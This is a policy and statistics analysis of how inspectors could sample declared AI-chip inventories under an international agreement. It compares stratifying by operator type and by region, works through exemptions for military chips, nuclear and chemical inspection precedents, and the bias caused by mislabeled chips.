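| Example | Owner of the chips | Owner of the building or land | Cloud provider | End user |
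|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work on Amazon's cloud | Not announced | Not announced | Amazon | US government agencies |
| Solstice supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory | Not announced | US Department of Energy | Oracle is a partner | Government and industry researchers |
| Chips that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave or a landlord | CoreWeave | OpenAI |
| AI machine at the Naval Postgraduate School | A private foundation received it | US Navy | None | Officers, faculty and research partners |
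| Planned data centers on Army bases | Not yet known | US Army owns the land | Not yet known | Commercial customers and probably the Army |

Amazon and Nvidia plan to put 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip) on Amazon's secure infrastructure for federal and national-security work classified at Impact Level 6 and above. Sorting chips by cloud provider would group these with the millions that serve Amazon's ordinary customers, even though many of them would count as military if sorted by end user.

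Government laboratories are harder to sort by ownership. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a 100,000-chip system called Solstice and a 10,000-chip system called Equinox. Government and industry will share the investment and the computing power, but the announcement does not name the chips' owner. If Solstice's chips are as powerful as the newest class in the invented inventory, the system will hold 250,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of that inventory's total.

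According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft gets some of its computing power from specialist cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Some data centers belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans. Epoch AI therefore attributes ownership informally, which is adequate for research but not for a treaty.

The owner of the land may matter too. The U.S. Army announced exclusive negotiations with two firms that would finance, build and run commercial data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (*Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The developers get the land in exchange for access to computing power, Task & Purpose reports. In November the Army offered land at nine bases (Wilkins, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, 2026). Such leases can run for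 50 years and give the agency that owns the land a right to inspect, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026).

For inspections, the operator is probably best defined as the organization that decides who may enter the room where the chip is kept. Inspectors have to deal with that organization anyway, and they will find out on arrival if the declaration named the wrong one. Under this rule, the classified chips on Amazon's cloud are military even if Amazon's staff run the servers, because entry depends on government clearance. Solstice is civilian if the laboratory can admit visitors without military approval. CoreWeave's chips are civilian no matter who rents them. A data center on an Army base is military if visitors need the Army's permission to pass the gate, which should be clear from the lease.

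The declaration should still list the owner, landlord, cloud provider and main customers, since inspectors can compare those entries with other records.

### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. These shares are based on chips sold, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

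The operator strata would be different if "operator" meant a chip's end user rather than its owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.2 million, together about 15% of everything sold, although the two companies owned very little of it. Use is also much harder to establish than ownership. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Inspectors would have better access to records than Epoch AI does, but a cloud company can reassign a chip within minutes, so an end-user label could be out of date by the time they arrived.

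Epoch AI's ownership breakdown has no military category, and little public information exists on military holdings. The US military's first Nvidia DGX GB300 has 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026). A new Air Force Research Laboratory supercomputer has 40,960 processor cores but only 16 H100s, according to *Centers News* from HPCMP, the Pentagon's supercomputing program. The same notice mentions "other restricted-access systems" without describing them. In one machine listed in HPCMP's *Unclassified Systems*, three of the four types of server have no AI chips, and the fourth has a single Nvidia A40, a chip designed mainly for graphics.

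Researchers have had to infer China's chip holdings from purchase documents. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a specific chip model. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also concludes from such documents that the Chinese military is acquiring advanced American chips. These records can show that a military buys chips, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many it has.

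The unclassified American systems have far fewer chips than the 100,000 planned for classified work on Amazon's cloud. Military holdings could therefore range from negligible to several times the goal quantity, and other governments might first learn how large they are from a declaration.

### Why each type may need its own procedure

Suppose hyperscalers hold 700,000 of the million H100-equivalents in the invented inventory, other civilian operators hold 250,000 and the military holds 50,000. The hyperscalers' share is close to Epoch AI's world figure, and the other two are guesses. At three checks per 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would allocate 210 of the 300 checks to hyperscalers, 75 to other civilian operators and 15 to the military.

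The argument for separate strata is based on the premise that some operators keep better records than others. This is plausible, since a company that rents out chips by the hour needs to know where they are, but there is little direct evidence for it. Suppose 0.1% of hyperscalers' entries are out of date and 1% of other civilians' entries are. Inspectors would then expect 0.2 innocent mismatches in their 210 checks on hyperscalers and 0.75 in their 75 checks on the others. If they excused mismatches at universities and small companies, a party could exploit that leniency by taking its chips there. It would be safer to require operators with poor records to correct them and then accept a second sample.

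Access rules do differ by operator type, as this stratification assumes, though perhaps less than the labels suggest. In January 2025, BIS published security conditions for foreign and American companies seeking special authorization to install advanced chips abroad. The conditions required 24-hour guards or intrusion detection, and no windows in the server area. BIS also said that companies should not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of certain countries, including China. An international inspectorate would probably employ such people, so they would need an escort even in a commercial data center. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing these conditions, but they show how strict civilian access can be. At military sites, the number of chips, or even the site's purpose, may also be secret.

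The argument also assumes that different types of operator will permit different checks. The strongest check described so far, a cryptographic signature together with a timed calculation, requires someone to disconnect a server and run the inspectors' program on it. A hyperscaler can move its customers' work to other servers first. A military operator may refuse to run foreign software on any machine that has handled secrets, and let inspectors see only the serial numbers. Nobody has tested which checks militaries would allow, but if they allow only weaker ones, inspectors will recognize fewer of the fakes they sample.

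If all three premises hold, it makes sense to negotiate a procedure for each type of operator. Only the last premise affects the number of checks, because inspectors need more checks when each one is weaker.

### The case against using operator type

Operator type is a poor guide to how powerful a chip is, because a hyperscaler, a university and an air force can all buy the same model. Sorting by operator therefore does not improve detection when a single goal quantity applies to the whole country.

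A separate military stratum may even make detection worse, because it gives negotiators something to bargain over. A government might ask inspectors to sample its military chips at half the usual rate. That would remove only seven or eight checks out of 300, so it could look like a minor concession. But if the government then took a full goal quantity from that stratum, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to about 78%.

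Both objections are good reasons not to let operator type determine the sampling rate. An agreement could set one rate per H100-equivalent for every chip in the country and let operator type determine only the inspection procedure. If an operator insisted on a procedure that makes fakes harder to recognize, the rate would rise to compensate, so a government that wanted more secrecy would have to accept more checks.

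The parties would still argue about how much a restriction weakens a check. They could settle this with a trial in which inspectors work under the proposed restrictions in a mock server room containing some replicas. If the inspectors recognized 20 of 40 replicas, their estimated chance of identifying one would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 35% to 65%. Cautious inspectors would plan for 35%. A party that wanted fewer checks could pay for a larger trial to narrow the interval.

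### A military stratum of 20,000 chips

Suppose the military's 50,000 H100-equivalents are 20,000 chips of the newest class, a tenth of all such chips in the invented inventory. If 4,000 of them, a full goal quantity, are missing or fake, checking 15 chips gives a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them.

If restricted access halves the identification probability, inspectors need about 30 checks, which raises the national total from 300 to 315. In general, the number of checks needed is 15 divided by the identification probability, so inspectors need 43 checks at 35% and 150 at 10%. If the restrictions make it impossible to recognize a fake, no number of checks is enough.

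Thirty checks is a small burden for an armed force with 20,000 chips, especially if most of them are in one or two buildings. Persuading it to allow useful checks is harder. One option, which Shavit and others have proposed, is to bring the sampled chips out of the secure area. The inspectors would name the serial numbers, and soldiers would carry the hardware to a room outside within a few hours. The inspectors could run every test there, which would raise the identification probability again and reduce the number of checks back toward 15. In Nvidia's largest systems several chips share one tray, so the base would have to remove the whole tray. Some militaries would also refuse to let hardware that has processed secrets leave the secure area, even briefly.

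These checks would show only that the chips are present, so a military could keep all 20,000 in their racks and still train a forbidden model on them. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that future treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses.

### What an exemption costs

A government may refuse inspections of its military chips altogether. Suppose the exempt chips hold *E* H100-equivalents, less than the goal quantity *M*. A party that wants *M* can take all of *E* without risk and needs only *M* − *E* from chips that inspectors might sample. At the usual sampling rate, the chance that they miss this smaller loss is $\beta^{(M-E)/M}$, so the detection probability is

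$$1-\beta^{\,1-E/M}$$

If *E* is at least *M*, the party needs none of the inspected chips, so the detection probability is zero. Inspectors can make up for a small exemption by checking the other chips more often, as if the goal quantity were *M* − *E*. The table applies this to the invented inventory, with *M* = 10,000 and β = 5%.

| Exempt H100-equivalents | Number of newest chips | Detection probability with the usual sampling rate | Checks needed to restore 95% |
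|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 72 | 94.7% | about 305 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 93% | about 330 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 89% | about 400 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 78% | about 600 |
| 9,000 | 3,600 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 4,000 or more | 0% | no number is enough |

An inspectorate could exempt a machine the size of the Naval Postgraduate School's with almost no effect. But exempting the whole military stratum in the example would leave five goal quantities uninspected, so the 285 checks on everything else would give no assurance that the country had kept all its declared chips.

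It seems more honest to treat exempt computing power as an allowance that the parties have decided not to verify than to assume that its owner will use it only as intended. The parties can then ask whether they would accept a secret project of that size. A defense ministry could object that the formula is too pessimistic, since it bought those chips for a purpose and would not give them up. This is a fair point about motive, but inspectors would have no way to check it, and the party might not need to move the chips if it could use them for forbidden work where they are.

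If they do agree on an exemption, they should cap it for the country as a whole. If the cap were instead 1,000 H100-equivalents per site, ten sites at that cap would together exempt a full goal quantity.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors deal with military sites

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for a nearly complete exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes to accept IAEA inspections, but all five have volunteered some of their facilities. Under the American agreement, in force since 1980, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities that leaves out any with "direct national security significance". The IAEA selects a few to inspect, and the United States can later remove a facility from the list. A further agreement, in force since 2009, gives inspectors more information and access but lets the United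 States decide when to apply a similar national security exclusion.

A chip agreement on this model would exempt the whole military stratum and let the government decide how large that stratum is. The voluntary inspections served mainly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. They were never meant to catch the inspected countries diverting material to weapons, since those countries already had nuclear weapons. This is the wrong model for an AI agreement, which would have to constrain the countries with the most chips.

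Countries without nuclear weapons have a narrower exemption. They may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as submarine fuel. They must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, and safeguards resume when the military use ends. Under a similar rule for chips, a government would declare how many of each model it had exempted but keep their locations secret. Other parties would then know *E*, or at least the government's figure for it, and could calculate the remaining detection probability.

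The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not exempt military sites. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. It can limit what inspectors see, which the treaty calls managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

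Managed access fits a chip inspection well. Soldiers could cover everything in a server room except the racks that hold the sampled chips, and inspectors would still choose which chips to see. The military chips would stay in the sample with a reduced identification probability, as in the 30-check plan. If inspectors could not test a chip in place, they could cite the duty to offer an alternative and ask for the chip to be brought out.

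Inspectors have less experience with managed access than the detailed rules suggest, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. However, routine chemical inspections have taken place on military bases. International inspectors monitored the US Army's destruction of chemical weapons at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas between 2005 and 2010. Pine Bluff is now one of the nine bases where the Army wants commercial data centers. The Army was destroying obsolete weapons there, so it had less to hide than it would in a working AI data center.

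Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The Army's plan would do the opposite. If ordinary commercial chips end up on military sites, many more of them will need managed access, and a government could more easily present them as military.

### Checking an operator label

Inspectors can check who controls a room more easily than who uses the chips in it. They can see whose guards are at the gate, whose staff have the keys and whose permission they needed to enter. Leases, staff lists and visitor logs should match what the inspectors see.

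The conditions BIS published in January 2025 provide a fairly complete list of documents to ask companies for. An authorized company had to report twice a year how many chips of each type it had installed in each facility, including any it had lost, moved or resold. It had to keep its records for five years, cooperate with audits and disclose most ownership stakes from China and certain other countries. It also could not have ties to military end users, including research agreements and joint activities.

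That last test is too broad for sorting a country's own operators. It would make all of Amazon a military operator if applied to the US armed forces, because Amazon has government contracts. Inspectors should label each room separately, so that only Amazon's classified servers are in the military stratum.

Inspectors can also compare the labels with evidence from outside the declaration. If a government declares no military chips, but its armed forces have published orders for particular chip models, inspectors can ask where those chips went. WireScreen's records show that such evidence exists for China, at least up to 2025. However, an armed force can stop publishing its orders, so a lack of published orders wouldn't show that it has no chips.

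If inspectors sample all chips at the same rate, a party gains little by mislabeling a chip's operator unless the label brings a weaker check or an exemption. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on chips labeled military, and ask the government to show that each room is under military control before accepting restricted access to it.

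## Region: sorting by geography

Sorting by region, like sorting by operator, does not help inspectors detect the loss of a national goal quantity. It might still help them plan travel, cover every part of the country, or account for places where chips are more likely to go missing or records are worse.

To test these uses, suppose the million H100-equivalents in the invented inventory are in four regions, each with the same mix of chips. The capital region holds 700,000 H100-equivalents, the north 150,000, the south 100,000 and the islands 50,000. At the usual rate of three checks per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the capital region gets 210 of the 300 checks, the north 45, the south 30 and the islands 15.

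### Where the large data centers are

AI computing power is concentrated in a small number of sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the three largest by power capacity are New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic use (about 1,037 megawatts); SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (946); and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824). Ranked by planned size, the top five are in five different states. Within the United States, a chip's site therefore matters much more than its region.

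China's sites are smaller. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which alone has more than the whole invented inventory. Yet Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, one of them also in Inner Mongolia.

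At the usual rate, Horinger would get about 24 checks and Colossus 2 about 340. Horinger held about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold, so inspectors who sampled that model at random would probably end up there even if they ignored geography.

Power capacity is a poor substitute for computing power when inspectors decide how many checks a site should get. New Carlisle has more power capacity than Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 has more computing power. Horinger has 170 megawatts in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2 has. A plan based on megawatts would give too many checks to sites with inefficient chips.

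The rest of China's computing power is harder to locate. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds and found that government policy and demand for AI are moving the industry inland. They also note that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. A declared inventory would replace such estimates with a list of addresses, so inspectors could see whether the chips are clustered.

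### Planning trips

Inspectors would visit the largest sites in every inspection, so small sites cause most of the travel problem. Suppose five campuses in the capital region hold 600,000 of the invented inventory's H100-equivalents, and 200 small sites across the country hold 2,000 each. The campuses get 180 checks, which inspectors can do in five visits. The other 120 checks are spread across about 90 small sites.

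Inspectors might save travel by visiting the small sites of only one randomly chosen region each year. But if a party emptied five small sites on the islands, enough to collect a full goal quantity, inspectors would have only a one in four chance of going there that year. If they visited each region once every four years, they would eventually find the empty sites, but the party could have used the chips for up to four years by then.

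It is better to draw the sample from the whole country first and use region only to plan the trips. One team could cover all the selected sites in the north in one trip. Operators of small sites could also send their selected chips to a regional inspection office, as in Shavit's proposal for a neutral site. This would replace about 90 visits with four. Neither method changes any chip's chance of selection.

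Travel costs are dangerous when they affect the sampling rate. If a check in the north costs four times as much as one elsewhere, the cost version of the Neyman rule halves the north's sampling rate relative to the other regions. The north then gets 23 checks instead of 45 if inspectors keep the usual rate elsewhere, and a party that takes its 10,000 H100-equivalents from the north is caught about 78% of the time instead of 95%.

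The cut reduces the inspection's cost from 435 units to 347. For the same 347 units, checking chips at an equal rate in every region would give a detection probability of about 91%, whichever region the party diverts chips from. An accountant would probably prefer to cut the expensive checks in remote regions, and a party that knew this could move the chips it meant to divert to one of those regions beforehand.

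Distance is also a poor predictor of what a check costs. Inspectors could make all 24 checks at Horinger in one trip, while 24 checks at small sites near a capital might take 20 separate visits. If China's inland construction produces large campuses, it may therefore lower the cost per check.

### Fixed quotas for each region

A negotiator might want a guarantee that inspectors will check every region, and random sampling nearly provides one. If inspectors draw 300 chips from the whole invented inventory, with each chip's chance proportional to its rating, the probability that none comes from the islands is about one in five million. A region with only 10,000 H100-equivalents would go unchecked only 5% of the time. This equals β because the sample is as likely to skip a region with exactly one goal quantity as it is to skip a missing goal quantity.

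Fixed quotas can be inefficient, and the best evidence comes from elections. After Minnesota's 2006 US Senate race, officials counted the ballots by hand in a random sample of precincts and compared the results with the machine count. State law required a sample from each of the 87 counties. Each county checked between two and eight precincts, for a statewide total of 202 out of 4,123, or about 5%. Hennepin County, the largest, checked eight of its 426 precincts, or less than 2%.

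Higgins, Rivest and Stark, in *Sharper p-Values For Stratified Election Audits*, calculated that if the apparent winner had really lost, an audit would have had at most a 1.6% chance of finding as little error as this one did. They found that maximum by searching for the hardest-to-detect pattern of errors that would change the winner. Errors in Hennepin County were relatively unlikely to be detected because it had many precincts and checked few of them.

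A sample of 109 precincts would have given equally strong evidence, assuming it found no larger error than the actual audit did. It would have included 11 precincts from the largest county instead of eight, and one from each of the smallest counties instead of two. Even simply dividing the sample in proportion to each county's number of precincts would have required only 122. Higgins and colleagues found the 109 with an approximate method, so an even smaller sample might have been enough.

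The same thing happens if chip inspectors give every region an equal quota. The table compares three ways to divide 300 checks in the invented inventory.

| Region | H100-equivalents | Checks: by computing power | Checks: by its square root | Checks: equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 700,000 | 210 | 142 | 75 |
| North | 150,000 | 45 | 66 | 75 |
| South | 100,000 | 30 | 54 | 75 |
| Islands | 50,000 | 15 | 38 | 75 |
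| Chance of detecting a full loss from the capital region | | 95% | 87% | 66% |

With equal quotas, inspectors would need 840 checks to bring the capital region back to 95%. A minimum of five checks per region would add no checks here, because even the islands already get 15, but inspectors would learn little about any one region from five checks. An inspectorate that wants a separate conclusion about each region needs to set a separate goal quantity for each one.

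### Geographic balance in chemical inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spreads its inspections across countries. Many take place at civilian plants that make ordinary organic chemicals and could, in some cases, make weapons. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay and Forman, 2015) reports that the OPCW had 4,278 such sites to choose from for 2015 and a budget for 169 inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires random selection that takes account of "equitable geographic distribution".

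When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first picked a country, giving each the same chance, and then picked a plant within it. A country's only plant was therefore 1,000 times as likely to be picked as any one plant in a country with 1,000. Member states later asked for more inspections of the plants most relevant to chemical weapons.

The method in OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), which took effect in 2012, gives equal weight to geography and relevance. For geography, a country with *n* plants in the selection pool gets this many points:

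$$1+\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

A country with four plants gets two points and a country with 400 gets 11, so 100 times as many plants bring only five and a half times the geographic weight. The OPCW scores each site's relevance on factors such as its output, its products and the time since its last inspection. It then applies the same square-root formula to each country's total score. Within a country, plants with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

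The OPCW also sorts the plants it has not yet inspected into three pools by relevance, and 85% of its first-time inspections are of plants in the top pool. Because it ranks plants within each country, every country with enough plants has some in the top pool. Inspectors may visit a plant at most twice a year. No country may receive more than 20 of these inspections a year, and the limit is lower for countries with fewer declared sites.

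Gülay and Forman describe a further guideline that at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of countries with inspectable facilities should receive an inspection each year. The method only just met the lower target in 2019, with inspections of these civilian plants in 37 countries (OPCW, 2020). It met the lower target but missed the higher one in the 2021 plan and in 2022 (OPCW, 2022; OPCW, 2023).

Judging by these rules, states wanted inspections to reach countries with small industries without placing an unlimited burden on those with large ones. Both aims are reasonable in a treaty among many governments. A government is more likely to accept inspections if it can see that its rivals are inspected too, and a violation by a small country would still matter.

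That argument supports a minimum for each country in a chip agreement, but it is much weaker for regions within one country. The same government is responsible for the chips in all four regions of the invented inventory, and the islands won't leave the agreement if the capital gets fewer checks than its share. If domestic politics requires a compromise, allocating checks in proportion to the square root of each region's computing power does less damage than equal quotas.

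### Regions with higher risk or worse records

Some places have a worse record of losing chips. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule describes them as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports are filed, so even this rule does not treat all companies in a risky country alike.

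Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is 66 times the goal quantity used here.

Past smuggling is a better guide to what private smugglers will do than to what a government will do. A smuggler depends on particular companies, warehouses and customs officers, which may be hard to replace in another region. A government that wants to divert its own declared chips can choose whichever region inspectors consider safe. Inspectors should therefore add checks in risky regions without removing any from the others. Doubling the inspection rate on the islands would take 15 extra checks and raise the chance of detecting a loss of 2,500 H100-equivalents there from 53% to 78%.

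There seems to be no direct evidence that the quality of chip records differs by region within a country, though it may vary with the amount of construction. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger shows computing power rising from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026, so a register 90 days old could have omitted almost half of what was there. This is a reason to ask for more frequent updates from expanding sites, which inspectors can identify directly, but not to treat an old data center in the same province differently.

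### Chips owned or rented abroad

A Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. China, Malaysia and the United States could each argue that one of the others should declare the chips.

Chinese companies commonly use computing capacity abroad. China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about a million of them through foreign clouds, according to IFP estimates reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million through foreign clouds. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to about four gigawatts. This figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western clouds.

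The new US rule is based on the customer instead of the data center's location. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or certain other countries. The threshold that Stan reports, 12 million units of aggregate TPP, is roughly the combined rating of 760 H100s. This makes sense for a rule about who may use American chips. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

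Assigning chips to their user's country would work badly for a declared inventory. China could not let inspectors into a building in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, and the customer renting a chip can change within minutes. The country where a chip is located should list it, as in Baker's scheme. Every chip then appears on exactly one list, and the government that declares it can also give inspectors access.

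If both countries belong to the agreement, the host country should share its entries for the foreign owner and main customers with the owner's government. The two governments can then compare records and find any chip that one reports sending abroad and the other never lists. If the host has not joined, the owner's country should list the chip and arrange access, or the parties should forbid placing chips there. Otherwise, a company could remove a full goal quantity from inspection by shipping it to a country outside the agreement.

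Listing chips by location does not show who uses them. Inspectors could find every declared chip in Malaysia without learning whether a Chinese laboratory was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. An agreement that limits what a country's companies may compute would need those customer records as well as the chip inventory.

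### Checking a location label

A false location is easier to expose than a false generation or operator, because inspectors need no performance test or company records to see that a chip is not at its listed address. A region is just a group of addresses, so if the agreement fixes the regional boundaries, a party cannot report the wrong region for a chip without also reporting the wrong site.

The party could still move chips to match the list. If inspectors toured the regions in a known order, the party might truck the same chips from one region to the next and give them new serial-number stickers. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting several regions at once, or by verifying each chip's identity cryptographically so that they recognize a chip they have already seen.

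Remote checks can help between visits. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

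This method can often confirm the country and sometimes the region, but not the building. Avellar and Grunewald note that it also reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses. They suggest using it as a first check and following up anomalies with video or a visit. If a chip in a declared inventory replies from the wrong region, that would be a good reason to inspect it in addition to the random sample.

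## When chips are declared in the wrong stratum

A stratified sample depends on labels that the inspected country supplies. Wrong labels can distort an estimate of missing computing power, and the country can deliberately mislabel its most valuable chips to put them in the strata that inspectors sample least.

### Honest errors, false labels and undeclared chips

An operator can declare chips in the wrong stratum by mistake, for example when a clerk picks the wrong model from a menu or when the company moves a rack and forgets to update the register. Survey statisticians often deal with such errors, and they call a business that turns out to belong to a different stratum from the one it was sampled in a "stratum jumper". Favre-Martinoz and Deroyon, in *Processing of Influential Values in Surveys*, a note from the French statistics office INSEE, write that it is "not rare" for stratum jumpers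 to make up 5% to 10% of a survey, and that the share rises as the list gets older.

A chip register should have fewer wrong performance classes than a business register has wrong size classes, because businesses can grow but a chip's model doesn't change. A chip's operator and location can change, so those labels will go out of date faster. Nobody knows the actual error rates for chip registers.

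A deliberately false label looks the same on the list as an honest error, but many of them together may show a pattern. Black explains in *Changes in Sampling Units in Surveys of Businesses* that the US Census Bureau seldom corrects the recorded industry of smaller businesses, partly because it expects errors in opposite directions to be about equally common and cancel out. A party that wants to hide computing power would always declare chips as less powerful than they are. If honest errors go either way equally often, the chance that five misclassified chips would all be more powerful than declared is about 3%. But honest errors may not be balanced for chips, because an operator that upgrades its servers without updating the register understates its computing power every time.

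Undeclared chips are a separate problem, because they have no label and no choice of strata can reach them.

The best evidence that people falsify records about AI chips comes from export control. Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, because much smuggling goes undetected. In the Super Micro case alone, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips were diverted. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an earlier estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024.

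China's official trade statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling, though it isn't proof.

These cases show that location and operator records can be false on a large scale. But most of them involve private traders, so they are much weaker evidence that a government would declare its newest chips as older ones.

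### When a false label pays

Declaring a chip in the wrong stratum helps a party avoid detection only if inspectors check the true and declared strata at different rates or in different ways. If inspectors sample every region at the same rate per H100-equivalent and use the same procedure everywhere, declaring a chip in the islands when it is in the capital does not change the chip's chance of selection, and it adds the risk that inspectors will look for the chip at the wrong address.

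More exactly, the chance that an inspection exposes a particular faulty entry is the sampling rate, $n_h/N_h$, times the identification probability, $q_h$. A party will compare this risk with $w_h$, the most computing power that one false entry in the stratum could conceal. It has no favorite stratum if

$$\frac{n_h}{N_h}\cdot\frac{q_h}{w_h}$$

is the same everywhere. Restricted access at military sites lowers $q_h$, which is why the sampling rate there has to rise.

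Performance class needs more care than the other labels because it also indicates how much computing power a chip has. A party that declares its newest chips as older ones understates its national total of computing power, even if inspectors sample every chip at the same rate. That could matter a great deal under an agreement that limits this total. Equal sampling rates would still remove the extra advantage of declaring those chips in a stratum that inspectors rarely check.

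### One chip that adds 30,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose inspectors follow the original 300-check plan for the invented inventory and want to estimate the true computing power of the 400,000 chips declared as older. They check 30 of them, so each sampled chip represents 13,333 chips. Twenty-nine are as declared, but one belongs to the newest class and has 2.5 H100-equivalents instead of 0.25. That difference of 2.25, multiplied by 13,333, adds 30,000 H100-equivalents to the estimate, or three goal quantities.

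The estimate is right on average, though it seems absurd. If only one of the 400,000 entries is wrong, inspectors will miss it 13,332 times out of 13,333 and estimate that nothing is hidden. The one time they find it, they will estimate that 30,000 H100-equivalents are hidden. The average is 2.25 H100-equivalents, the amount the wrong entry conceals.

An estimate that is right on average can still be nearly useless in a single inspection. If a party lists 4,444 of the newest chips as older ones, it hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate has a standard error of about 17,000. If it mislabels only 400, it hides 900 H100-equivalents, and the standard error is still about 5,200. If inspectors find one wrong label in 30 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the number of wrong entries in the class runs from about 340 to 69,000.

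Krapavickaitė (2022), in *Impact of Stratum Composition Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates*, found a similar effect in simulations with modified business data. Even a low probability that a business changes stratum had a large effect on accuracy.

According to Black, the Census Bureau sampled a business that it believed had annual sales of about $500,000. It gave the business a weight of 440, so the business stood for itself and 439 similar ones. The business then reported sales of about $1.1 million in its first five months. At the original weight, it added about $480 million to estimated retail sales over those months, when the Bureau would have expected about $90 million.

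### Why moving the chip to its true class causes bias

Inspectors did not draw the misplaced chip from the newest class, but they may be tempted to weight it as if they had. They checked 150 of the 200,000 chips in that class, so each checked chip has a weight of about 1,333. Using that weight would make the misplaced chip count for a tenth as much, and the estimate would look far more sensible.

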